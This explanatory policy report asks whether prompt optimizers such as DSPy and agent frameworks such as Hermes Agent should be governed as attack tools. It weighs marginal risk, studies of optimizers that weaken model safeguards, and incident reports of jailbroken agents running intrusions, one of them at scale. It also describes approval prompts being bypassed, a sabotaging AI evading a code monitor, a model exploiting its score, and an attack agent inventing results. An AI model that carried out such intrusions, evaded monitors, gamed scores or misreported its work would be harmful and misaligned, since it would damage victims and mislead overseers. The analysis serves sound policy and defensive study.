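# Should open prompt optimizers and AI agent frameworks be governed as attack tools?

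## The tools, the misuse and the question of control

Prompt optimizers and agent frameworks are software used with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A prompt optimizer improves the instructions that a model receives. An agent framework lets the model take actions, such as searching the web, running other programs and working through long tasks. Many of these tools are free, and anyone can copy them. People use them for ordinary work, but the same software can also automate attacks on the models themselves or on other people's computers, which makes it dual-use. Governments, code-sharing sites and AI companies have to decide whether to treat it as attack equipment.

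### Terms

Companies that run language models use safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) to stop harmful use. A provider might train its chatbot to decline requests for malicious software, screen its answers with a second program, and close the accounts of people who keep asking. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should make it refuse. For example, a user has jailbroken the chatbot if it refuses a plain request for malicious software but writes the software when the user rewords the request.

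Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. An AI company might pay outside specialists to try to jailbreak a new model before release, then fix the weaknesses they find. The specialists may use exactly the same methods as a criminal would.

A prompt optimizer tests and rewrites a model's instructions to raise a score the user chooses, which can be anything the user can measure. Suppose a shop wants a model to sort incoming emails into orders, complaints and questions. The owner supplies 200 emails that staff have already sorted. The optimizer tries one wording of the instructions, counts how many emails the model sorts correctly, changes the wording, counts again, and keeps the version with the best count. DSPy is one such optimizer.

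An agent framework is software that lets a language model use tools, keep notes and carry out tasks in many steps. For example, a model asked to find the cheapest supplier of printer paper can search the web, save the prices in a file and draft an order. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports more than 100 open-source frameworks on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other developers had made over 70,000 forks, or copies to build on, of these frameworks. One general framework, Hermes Agent, has been found in real intrusions.

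The last term is the open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Meta's Llama models are an example. A hospital can run one on its own machines to keep patient records in the building, but a criminal can also use one without any provider seeing the requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that licence terms do little to restrict its use. They cite Meta's licence, which forbade military use, though the Chinese military allegedly used the models anyway. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data.

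Most of these terms have settled meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines jailbreaking, red-teaming, AI agents and open-weight models in its glossary, but has no entry for prompt optimizers or agent frameworks. The nearest term is "scaffolding", defined as additional software that helps a model perform certain tasks, with a calculator app as the example. That definition would be little help to a legislator who wanted to regulate either kind of tool.

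### What automation adds

Prompt optimizers and agent frameworks can both save an attacker labour. A person can set a prompt optimizer to maximize a score that rewards getting past safeguards, and a framework that runs programs for an office can also run them against a stranger's network.

A rough calculation shows why it matters that attackers can easily repeat their attempts. Developers now layer their safeguards so that one catches what another misses, and attacks succeed less often than they did. But the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get through about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, which makes *p* about 7%. Fifty attempts would then succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since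 attackers learn from failures and providers notice patterns, so the 97% is only an illustration. A provider can count attempts and close an account after the twentieth, but no provider is counting when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

### From general tools to attack tools

Software that can be used in an attack ranges from general-purpose tools to purpose-built attack tools. General-purpose tools, such as DSPy and Hermes Agent, are built for ordinary work. Add-ons fall in between. They are modules, scoring rules or sets of instructions that someone attaches to a general-purpose tool to use it for attack. Purpose-built attack tools have the main function of breaking or testing defences, whoever uses them. One example is Metasploit, a free program for penetration testing (simulated attacks that a system's owner has authorised). *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of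 Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes other examples, models built for offensive hacking that sellers released on darknet forums in early 2025.

The scale sorts software by what its makers built it for, not by the harm it does. A security firm may use Metasploit lawfully every day, and a thief may do damage using a general framework with no add-on. In its forecast to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it almost certain that most threat groups below the top tier will focus on using or repurposing commercial and open-source AI models.

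Rule-makers have to decide where on this scale control begins, and each starting point has drawbacks. A rule that begins at purpose-built attack tools covers a short list of fairly recognisable programs, but it misses general frameworks with add-ons and heavily burdens professional testers. Starting at the add-ons covers those frameworks, but the regulator then has to define an add-on, which may be only a page of text, and a red team and a criminal may hold identical copies. Starting at general-purpose tools covers everything, but the shop with its 200 emails would then need a licence.

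Misuse is also hard to identify from behaviour. The security expert Anne Neuberger has observed that attackers and defenders of a network begin with the same steps. A provider that sees a customer searching code for flaws cannot tell from the search alone whether the customer is attacking or defending.

### Marginal risk

An attack carried out with a tool does not show how much a restriction would have achieved, because the attacker might have done the same damage without it. Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do. The best-known method for assessing it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote about open-weight models and asked assessors to take six steps:

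1. Identify the threat: who would attack, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. Establish which defences exist without it, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds to that existing risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that the six were not necessarily wrong, but that none of them could show by itself that open models had increased the danger.

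They also worked through two cases. They found considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without consent, because people without any skill could use a suitably tuned open model to make pictures of a chosen person, and many such models ran on a phone. They rated the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had Metasploit and fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until something breaks, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model. That rating applied to February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers had. By May 2025, De Gregorio could cite an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, that scored over 90% on a test of offensive hacking knowledge, though a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of ability to carry out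 real intrusions. The six steps are still usable, but the low rating needs reassessing.

The same steps apply to tools if one asks what attackers would do without the tool instead of without the model. In an invented example, intruders break into 200 small firms a year in a country before agent frameworks exist. Attackers adopt the frameworks, and the number rises to 300. Defenders then use the same frameworks to find and fix holes in their own systems, and the number falls to 260. The marginal risk of the frameworks, after defence, is 60 additional break-ins a year.

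The yearly total would return to 200 if everyone obeyed a ban, but would rise to 300 if only defenders did, which is worse than the 260 without a ban. If all defenders comply and the ban removes a share *f* of the attackers' gain, the total is 200 + 100 × (1 − *f*). On these figures, the ban helps only if *f* exceeds 0.4, meaning that it removes more than 40% of what attackers gained. Much of the argument over dual-use software is about the size of *f*, though people seldom estimate it.

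The answer also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the attackers' extra 100 break-ins came from ten frameworks released one after another, each adding ten. Each framework adds at most 5% to the number of break-ins just before its release, but all ten together add 50% to the number before the first release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn of this "boiling frog" effect among AI companies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. At least six of these companies had safety policies that referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds developers inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations still had no common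 baseline.

The maintainer of a free framework can nearly always answer critics by pointing to another free framework. This reply is often correct, but it is only an argument against singling out one project. Frameworks as a class may still have made attacks easier.

Percentages can also mislead, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Even a sound estimate of marginal risk does not settle what to do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risk and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

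### Three positions

One position is to restrict or license the tools themselves. This would act before any harm occurs, and it might reach the attacker who runs an open-weight model at home, where no provider can monitor its use. Even an imperfect barrier could deter people with little skill. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to restrict prompt optimizers or agent frameworks specifically. The closest proposals concern models. De Gregorio wants controls on specific high-risk capabilities, such as reliably producing working attacks on critical flaws, and suggests exploring licences or identity checks for the most sensitive components while the rest of the model stays open. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. Either idea would be hard to extend to tools because copies are already in circulation. Doing so may also burden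 small projects most. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) expected licensing to harm developers of open models disproportionately, and a volunteer who maintains a framework has even less money for lawyers.

A second position leaves the tools open and acts against attack add-ons and the people who misuse them. Kapoor and colleagues take this approach to sexual images, judging it generally infeasible to stop the spread of general image models but feasible and warranted to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to make such images. The analogy with hacking is imperfect because a model tuned to make sexual images of people who have not consented has almost no legitimate users, while red teams routinely use add-ons that test a model's safeguards. Supporters of this position need a way to distinguish misuse from legitimate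 testing, by intent or by permission, and have to accept that punishment usually comes after the damage.

The third position also leaves the tools open, but puts the controls on models and services. Its supporters look for control points, where someone such as a model provider or a company that rents out computing power can refuse, watch or stop a use. Bommasani and colleagues favour a version of this, arguing that some interventions work better at choke points downstream of the model, though they were not writing about optimizers or frameworks. A provider can update its safeguards in a day and does not need to know which software sent a request. The approach is weakest for open-weight models, which need no provider, and the *International AI Safety Report* put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025.

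Some participants hold none of these three positions. Brian Williamson, writing in 2026 for CEPA, a policy institute, opposes restricting models or access to them, arguing that determined attackers will get comparable capability anyway while defenders are left waiting. Wong's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (2025) recommends legal shields that vary with the level of risk, along with accountability within the open-source community. The positions can also overlap, since a government could both prosecute misusers and regulate providers.

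### Five questions

Older fields have longer records than AI of dealing with things that serve both attack and defence. Publishers of attack code, export controllers, biosecurity bodies and criminal courts have all had to draw such lines. Their experience is easier to compare with the same five questions put to each case:

- **What did they control?** It may have been a tool, a piece of information, an act, a person or a service.
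- **How did they define it?** A definition by technical features catches different things from a definition by purpose, and both can catch the wrong people.
- **Who could enforce it?** A rule needs someone with the power to refuse, remove or punish, and with enough sight of the use to know when.
- **What exemption did defenders get?** Testers and researchers may need the controlled thing itself, and an exemption that takes months to obtain is of little use during an attack.
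- **What happened afterwards?** Misuse may have fallen, moved elsewhere or carried on as before, and defenders may have stopped work they used to do.

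## DSPy: a prompt optimizer that cannot tell what it is optimizing for

DSPy is a free Python library for building programs around language models and automatically improving the instructions in those programs. It grew out of research that began at Stanford University's natural language processing group in February 2022. DSPy's *Roadmap Sketch* (2024) lists Omar Khattab, then at Stanford and the data company Databricks, as project lead. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, starts from the problem that developers were writing long instructions by hand, through trial and error, and models are sensitive to how a request is worded. With DSPy, a developer declares what goes into a program and what should come out, and the library works out the wording.

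DSPy had 160,000 downloads a month in August 2024. By autumn 2026, pepy.tech showed 5.4 million in 30 days. That figure includes downloads by automated systems that fetch a new copy each time they test a program, so nobody knows how many people use DSPy. Its home page names Databricks, Shopify and Dropbox among the companies that run it in their products. The bank Nubank uses it to develop customer support, medical researchers have used it to look for errors in clinical notes, and Hermes Agent uses it to improve its own instructions.

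*How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a typical commercial use. Dropbox has a chat agent that answers questions using a company's documents and messages. Staff rated a sample of its conversations, and engineers used DSPy to make automatic judges agree more closely with those ratings. They then used the judges to optimize the agent's instructions. Incomplete answers fell by 26%. The team generated six candidate versions in two weeks, after writing five by hand in the previous month.

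### One optimization run

This example returns to the shop that wants a model to sort its customers' messages. It uses GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), one of several optimizers in DSPy. GEPA rewrites the instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged. All the numbers in these five steps are invented.

1. **Examples.** Staff sort 300 old messages by hand. The owner puts 50 away for a final test, gives the optimizer 50 to learn from and keeps 200 for comparing versions.
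2. **A score.** The owner writes a short function that gives 1 point if the model sorts a message as the staff did, and 0 if it does not. With a one-line starting instruction, the model gets 148 of the 200 messages right, or 74%.
3. **Proposed instructions.** The optimizer runs the model on ten of the learning messages, and the model gets seven right. A second language model reads the instructions and the three errors. All three customers were asking about late parcels, which staff file under complaints, so the second model adds a rule about late parcels. The first model now gets nine of the ten right.
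4. **Selection.** Because the new version did better on the ten messages, the optimizer tries it on the 200, where it gets 166 right (83%). Another version gets only 160 right, but it handles some orders that the better version gets wrong. GEPA keeps both and may build on either. After many rounds, the best version gets 178 right (89%).
5. **A check on unseen examples.** The owner runs the winner on the 50 messages put away at the start. It gets 43 right (86%), compared with 37 (74%) for the starting instruction.

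GEPA keeps the weaker version in step 4 because a search that always builds on the best version so far tends to get stuck. The last step catches instructions that fit the practice examples too closely. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that in one case GEPA expanded a software agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. The added text consisted of lessons about individual practice tasks and transferred badly to new ones.

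A simple run costs about $2 and takes around ten minutes, according to DSPy's guide to its optimizers. The guide also reports an informal test similar to the hypothetical shop, in which a small OpenAI model improved from 66% to 87% at sorting messages from bank customers. However, the optimizer in that test retrained the model instead of rewriting its instructions.

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the gains more carefully on six tasks, including mathematics, questions whose answers are spread over several documents, and delegating requests to another model without leaking private details. The average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and from 53.0 to 65.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. The gains were uneven. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69 on one set of multi-document questions, but only from 48 to 53 on following detailed instructions.

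The GEPA paper also compares GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters by rewarding good answers. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored about six points higher on average and used roughly 3,900 trial runs per task, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still did better on one of the two mathematics tests. These results explain why companies want prompt optimizers, because a firm can get much of the benefit of retraining a model for a few dollars, even without access to its parameters.

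### The score comes from the user

In DSPy, a better prompt is one that scores higher on the user's scoring function. DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* describes three common kinds of function, which compare an output with a human expert's answer, apply a fixed rule, or use another language model to judge the output. Its example function, for a program that writes haiku, gives a poem 0 if the text names the season outright and 1 otherwise. The guide acknowledges that this is not a firm rule of haiku. The optimizer would treat this score the same way as a hospital's measure of diagnostic accuracy, because in both cases it receives a number and looks for instructions that raise it.

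Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the score, so that GEPA searched for instructions that made a model worse at competition mathematics. The instructions still had to include everything needed to solve the problems. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The same search procedure had produced the gains on the six tasks.

Likewise, a developer writing protective instructions for a chatbot tries to lower a measure of harmfulness, while a red team and a criminal both try to raise it. No function in the library records whether the person raising it has permission.

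GEPA passes on text as well as a number. The second model, which rewrites the instructions, reads the outputs and any written comments on them, and these may reveal the purpose. But the user chooses that model, and the library only forwards the text. A commercial provider running the model may recognise the purpose and refuse, but there is no such check if the user runs an open-weight model.

### What the misuse finding supports

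*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) found that off-the-shelf DSPy optimizers raised the judged harmfulness of answers in all four models tested. In one small open-weight model, it rose from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper, presented at a student research workshop in March 2026, is good evidence that software built for ordinary improvement can weaken safeguards.

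It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is. All four models date from 2025, and the figures may not hold for newer ones. The effect also varied between models. One already averaged 0.645 before any optimization, which left the optimizers little to add.

A language model, GPT-5.1, judged the answers. The authors checked 25 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with them. Even if all 25 were clearly right, the model's error rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. The study covered four models, each with a baseline and three optimizers, so the 25 checks average fewer than two for each of the 16 combinations.

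*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to worry about such judges. It compared automatic judges of harm with 6,642 human-verified labels, on answers that various attack methods had drawn from four open-weight models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Much of the apparent success of some attacks came from harmless answers that a judge had marked as harmful, and human raters did not reliably find answers more harmful after longer optimization. The audit used answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which probably made the task harder than usual, and it did not test GPT-5.1. It therefore does not refute the rise from 0.09 to 0.79, but a rise that large, scored by a model alone, needs a larger human check.

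For regulating the library, the study's missing comparison matters more than its judge. Shamsi and colleagues compared optimized instructions with a plain starting instruction, but they did not test a purpose-built attack tool or a home-made script on the same models with the same number of attempts. Their results therefore show what optimization can do, but not how much of that depends on DSPy being public, which is the library's marginal risk. Model providers need that comparison less, because if automated rewording gets past their safeguards, the safeguards need work whichever program did the rewording.

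### How hard is DSPy to replace?

Restricting DSPy would achieve little if attackers can easily get the same function elsewhere, and much of the evidence suggests they can. The 2024 roadmap described DSPy as conceptually having "an extremely small core", surrounded by about 20,000 lines of code. The developers expected to remove some 6,000 of those lines by using another library to connect to models. DSPy's list of community projects includes nine ports and rewrites in eight other programming languages. GEPA is also available without DSPy. According to GEPA's *Showcase*, Google includes it in a free kit for building agents and in a hosted cloud service, and several smaller companies have built it into their own products.

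Coding agents, language models that write and run software, may make even these copies unnecessary. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a general-purpose coding assistant that carries out the GEPA procedure from plain-English directions. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) makes the broader claim in its title. Someone who has such an agent can ask it for an optimizer without knowing that DSPy exists.

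A restriction on DSPy would also stop few people. A DSPy user has to supply examples and write a scoring function in Python. Anyone who can do that can probably write a simple loop that tries a prompt, scores it, asks a model for a better one and keeps whichever scores higher. The restriction would work only on people who can use the library but can't write that loop themselves, and a coding agent can help them write it.

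Some evidence suggests, however, that a simple loop works less well than a carefully designed one. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced GEPA's selection rule with one that always built on the current best version, the average gain across four harmless tasks with Qwen3 8B fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. A crude script might lose half the benefit or more, since the simplified version still had the rest of GEPA's machinery. But the better rule fits on a page of their published paper, so it would remain public even if the code were restricted. Nobody has shown whether the same gap exists in attacks on safeguards.

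In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working from a collection of published attack methods produced new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods in tests on two open-weight models. This supports the view that agents can write attack software. But the agents did much worse when they started with only one earlier method, even with internet access. Most of their progress came from recombining and tuning methods that other people had invented. Claudini's methods also need access to a model's parameters, so they could not directly replace DSPy in an attack on a closed commercial model.

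The result suggests that a collection of specialised attack methods may be harder for an agent to replace than a general optimizer. A rule aimed at DSPy would not cover such collections, even though they contribute more to an attack. Extending the rule to cover them would mean applying it to methods that researchers published openly and that defenders also use.

In the invented example of the 200 firms, a ban helped only if it removed more than 40% of what attackers had gained. A ban on DSPy would probably remove only a small share, because attackers could still use ports, copies and coding agents. Nobody has measured that share, so this judgement is based on how available the alternatives are. It would change if tests that used human raters and gave each method the same number of attempts found that DSPy did far better than anything an ordinary programmer or a coding agent could build in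 a day.

### What defenders would lose

Safety researchers use the same optimizers. DSPy's project list includes a paper on protective instructions that cut the success rate of one attack from 75% to 5%. The GEPA showcase describes how researchers at Stanford used the optimizer to make 11 leading models write code with fewer security flaws. Other researchers used it to better detect hidden backdoors in code written by AI.

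Optimizers also make tests harder to pass. In one project in the showcase, researchers tested a monitor meant to catch an AI that sabotages the code it writes. Safety fell from 79% with handwritten instructions for the simulated saboteur to 59% with instructions from GEPA. A team that had relied on the handwritten test would have trusted its monitor too much. Shamsi and colleagues similarly argue that fixed lists of harmful requests underestimate the risk from an attacker who adapts. *Claudini* goes further and argues that every new defence should at least be tested against automated attack research.

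Another advantage of prompt optimizers for safety work is that people can read what they produce. Biddulph and Carroll, whose study also appears in the showcase, examined optimized instructions that led a model to exploit flaws in the score instead of doing the task properly. The instructions described the trick in plain English, and deleting those lines stopped the behaviour. When a model learns a similar trick through reinforcement learning, the trick is stored in the model's parameters, where reviewers can't simply read it.

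Shamsi and colleagues defend open study of these weaknesses but also ask for "appropriate safeguards, access controls, and monitoring" when people use such methods in practice. They do not say who should operate the controls.

### Controls on a library that runs on the user's machine

The maintainers could add a licence term that forbids harmful use. DSPy's current MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software "without restriction". A new term would cover future versions, but people who already have a copy could keep using it under the old terms. Many users are also slow to change versions. Version 3.2.1 made up 41% of downloads over a recent quarter, although the maintainers had released at least four newer versions by October 2026. The term might influence companies whose lawyers read licences, but it would hardly affect criminals, because the maintainers would have to identify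 and sue them to enforce it. It would also need an exception for red teams, or it would forbid their safety work too.

A filter that refused suspicious scoring functions would have to guess the purpose of arbitrary code, which may only call another model to rate the output. A search for words about harm would flag red teams and content moderators, and might also flag the system for detecting suicide risk that University of Maryland researchers built with DSPy. A criminal could also remove the filter, because DSPy comes as about a megabyte of source code that anyone can edit, and nobody at the project can see what happens to it after the download. A filter might still discourage casual misuse, but even a casual misuser would need the skill to write a scoring function.

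Registration would require users to identify themselves before downloading the library. Most people get DSPy from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which hosts free Python software. PyPI's *DSPy* page carries a notice that the index distributes packages and is not an auditing service. PyPI would have to check identities for a library with some 200,000 downloads a day, many of them by machines. The rule would also have to cover GitHub, the nine ports and every product that includes GEPA. Even a complete register would seldom help an investigation, because an optimized prompt is ordinary text that may not show which program produced it.

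All three measures are more practical where a company runs the optimizer as a service. Google's cloud platform has customer accounts, so Google can see who is using GEPA there, set conditions and withdraw access. A hosted service like this is the most natural place for the access controls and monitoring that Shamsi and colleagues want, although a customer Google turns away can still download the free version.

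The other control point is the model, since a provider that hosts it can see an optimizer's repeated requests and stop them. This control has also cut off safety researchers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because providers often suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful text to be judged.

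## Hermes Agent: a general agent framework found in real intrusions

Hermes Agent is a free agent framework that the AI company Nous Research launched in February 2026. A user installs it on a computer or server and connects it to a language model and a messaging app such as Telegram, Slack or WhatsApp. The user sends it tasks in ordinary language, and it carries them out by running programs on the machine. It keeps notes between tasks and can save a successful method as a "skill", a written procedure to follow next time. It takes less technical skill to use than DSPy, which requires the user to write a scoring function.

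The framework has the same permissive MIT licence as DSPy and contains no language model. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, it works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and with any other service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

Most of Hermes Agent's uses are harmless. Nous Research's *Optional Skills Catalog* lists about 140 add-ons, including ones that build company valuations in Excel, dim the lights at home, make flashcards, search for drug candidates or turn a photo of handwriting into a font. One of them runs DSPy. Six are listed under security, including one that removes a person's details from data brokers' lists and one that tests websites with the owner's permission.

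Toolradar, a software directory, listed Hermes Agent at about 249,000 GitHub stars by September 2026 and called it the year's fastest-growing open-source agent framework. DEV.co's *hermes-agent* reported 38,700 forks in July. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. Traffic is a closer measure of use. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Is Hermes Agent* (2026) reports that in May, Hermes Agent ranked first by daily traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, with 224 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. Published reports describe only a handful of intrusions involving it, although others may have gone unnoticed.

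### The jailbreaking add-on

Nous Research has distributed Hermes Agent with an add-on for jailbreaking language models. In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this add-on on an attacker's server and described it as bundled with the framework. By late November the catalogue listed it as optional, meaning it comes with the download but stays inactive until the user installs it. Its status may not have changed, since "bundled" could also describe an optional add-on. Nous Research has moved other niche add-ons to the optional list to keep the default set short, but it does not appear to have explained publicly how it treats this one.

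Because the jailbreaking tool is listed as optional, users don't get it unless they install it. Installation takes a single command, so the listing hardly slows down anyone who wants the tool.

The maintainers' security work mostly protects the person running the agent. The May release notes, *NousResearch/hermes-agent v2026.5.28* (2026), describe new defences against text in a tool's output or the agent's stored notes that is meant to hijack the agent. The framework also prompts for approval before running a command that could be dangerous. Neither measure protects outsiders from the owner, and the defences against hijacking also protect an agent run by a criminal.

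### An autonomous campaign that compromised nothing

Unit 42 traced the server to a Chinese-speaking operator who ran Hermes Agent with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers could follow the work closely because the agent had mistakenly exposed the logs, target lists and access keys to the internet. It did this by starting a file server in the operator's home directory in response to a Telegram command.

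The log of one session in May shows what the agent did after the operator gave it a single task. It chose a product with a known flaw and downloaded an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) that someone else had posted on GitHub. It found 84 installations, but the only one running a vulnerable version lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent gave up on the product, compared ten other product families and settled on one with 25,209 installations in China. It probed about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions. Exploiting them required a web form that anyone could use, and the agent found three forms on one target, but all of them required a login. By the end of the log, the agent had scanned more than 50 other targets without finding a way in.

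Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems generous, because an ordinary script can also check the version numbers of 40 servers in minutes. The agent's more unusual behavior was dropping a poor target, reading about alternatives and picking a new one without asking the operator.

The operator also attacked by hand, with more success, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. The operator attempted more than 460 targets across both methods, and about 3% were confirmed successes, all of them manual. The real number may be higher, because the operator had deleted the target list for one batch of attacks before the researchers saw the server.

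These results do not show that people are better at this than agents. The manual attacks used different flaws in different products. AI may also have helped with them, since the operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, full access to the folders used for developing exploits. Unit 42 found an overlap between those folders and the successful attacks, but recovered no Codex logs and could not tell what the tool had done.

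OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After further attempts, OpenAI disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 shared any findings. The operator used Anthropic's Claude Code for little more than testing the connection. Unit 42 infers that controls at the Western providers probably led the operator to choose DeepSeek, the most permissive model. Convenience may also have played a part, because the operator connected to DeepSeek directly but reached both Western tools through a third-party relay that made the traffic harder to trace.

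### BabidiGhost: 1,093 servers for about $27

The operator in Unit 42's case was a self-described security researcher. *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), by the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, describes a much less skilled criminal who did more damage. SOCRadar believes BabidiGhost is one French-speaking person who wanted to sell data and commit fraud. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t*, which covers SOCRadar's first report, notes that he could not find his own output files.

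Over nine days in November 2026, he typed 1,801 orders in plain language. Hermes Agent, again running on a DeepSeek model, wrote the scanners, exploits and scripts for stealing data. It targeted more than 50 organisations, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. Of the 14 that SOCRadar studied in depth, the agent breached two, partly breached three, failed against four and only scouted the other five. It stole an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from 13 town halls.

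A week later SOCRadar published its analysis of a second server, where the agent itself had run, and the operation turned out to be much larger. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* reports that in four weeks the agent targeted 19,979 installations of Metabase, a program that companies use to view their own databases, and gained full administrator rights on 1,093 of them (5.5%). The recorded bill for the model was about $27, or 2.5 cents per compromised server, excluding the operator's time and at least 15 other servers he used.

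The agent also took control of the videoconferencing equipment of a United Nations office in Kenya and of the central account system of a French local government body. In Belgium, 7,647 people received a fake demand to pay a fine. SOCRadar confirmed the theft of only seven payment cards or slightly more. It counted only damage for which it had evidence, because the agent had invented results at least once.

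On 14 November the agent lost its API key, the code that identifies a paying customer to a model's provider. This was at most an interruption, because the second server showed that the operator was still giving orders on 25 November. SOCRadar's first report had treated the loss as the end of the operation, because afterwards the only activity on the first server came from hidden programs, which kept sending signals until the next day. It is unclear who revoked the key or how the operator got access to a model again.

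### Carbonato and the Thai finance ministry

Other attackers have used Hermes Agent for narrower jobs. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that uses an ordinary script to break into servers left open without a password and look for more servers nearby. The script then installs Hermes Agent, unchanged except for a 39-line file of instructions. The agent takes orders over Telegram and collects passwords and other credentials, above all keys to paid AI models.

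*Carbonato* needs little preparation for each victim. In July 2026, the security company Hunt.io found an attacker who had prepared more, as described in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. This operator had written scripts for the ministry's own systems and bypassed the framework's approval prompts so that the agent could work alone. The attackers breached several systems inside the ministry's network, according to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026). In October, Unit 42 published *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026), which it files under both Hermes Agent and DeepSeek. It describes someone who got around a model's safeguards to plan telephone fraud and to steal credentials and databases.

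### Dividing up the responsibility

An intrusion like this can depend on the framework, a jailbreak, the model, public exploit code and an unpatched or badly protected target. Their effects multiply, so it is hard to divide the blame among them. If a fraction *v* of the 19,979 Metabase servers was vulnerable, and the agent took over a fraction *s* of those, then the number taken over was 19,979 × *v* × *s* = 1,093.

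If *v* was 10%, a figure invented for this example, about 2,000 servers were vulnerable and the agent took over 55% of them, or about 1,100. If the owners had patched half of the vulnerable servers, the total would have fallen to about 550. If the criminal had used a less effective framework that succeeded 50% of the time, it would have fallen only to about 1,000. Removing the framework entirely might have cut the total to nearly zero, but so might removing the model or the vulnerable servers. How easily an attacker can replace each part therefore matters most to a regulator.

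The reports show the effect of the target's defences most clearly, because BabidiGhost used one agent against many kinds of defence. Eleven password-guessing scripts failed against accounts that also required a one-time code. The agent found 49 bank addresses but could reach none of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved sources. It got into the insurer through a Metabase flaw that had been public since 2023, and it reached the town halls' files through a weak password. Of these cases, this comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment, although banks differ from town halls in many other ways.

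Public exploit code mattered in both of the larger cases. SOCRadar found no zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. All seven flaws in Unit 42's report were already public, and the agent looked for ready-made code instead of finding new flaws itself. The reports do not establish whether it could have written working exploits from the public descriptions alone. If it could, removing the published code would have hindered it less.

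The evidence about the model's role is suggestive. OpenAI's refusals show that a provider can obstruct an attacker, but the operator's move to DeepSeek shows that refusals achieve little when another provider is more lenient. Nobody ran the same tasks through Hermes Agent with a stricter model, so the size of the model's effect is unknown. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, but the operator in Unit 42's case sent requests to the company's own service. DeepSeek was therefore in a position to notice the attack, and provider-level controls might have affected it.

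How much jailbreaking contributed is harder to judge. Unit 42 lists Nous Research's add-on as available to the operator but does not report that it had any effect. BabidiGhost's jailbreak came instead from a toolkit that SOCRadar had linked in September to a French-speaking criminal group. With it, the model refused only 41 of 5,779 requests, or 0.7%, but nobody can say how much the jailbreak achieved without knowing how many requests the model would have refused without it. Nous Research could withdraw its add-on with little effect on people who use the framework for spreadsheets, but nothing in these cases suggests that doing so would have spared any victim.

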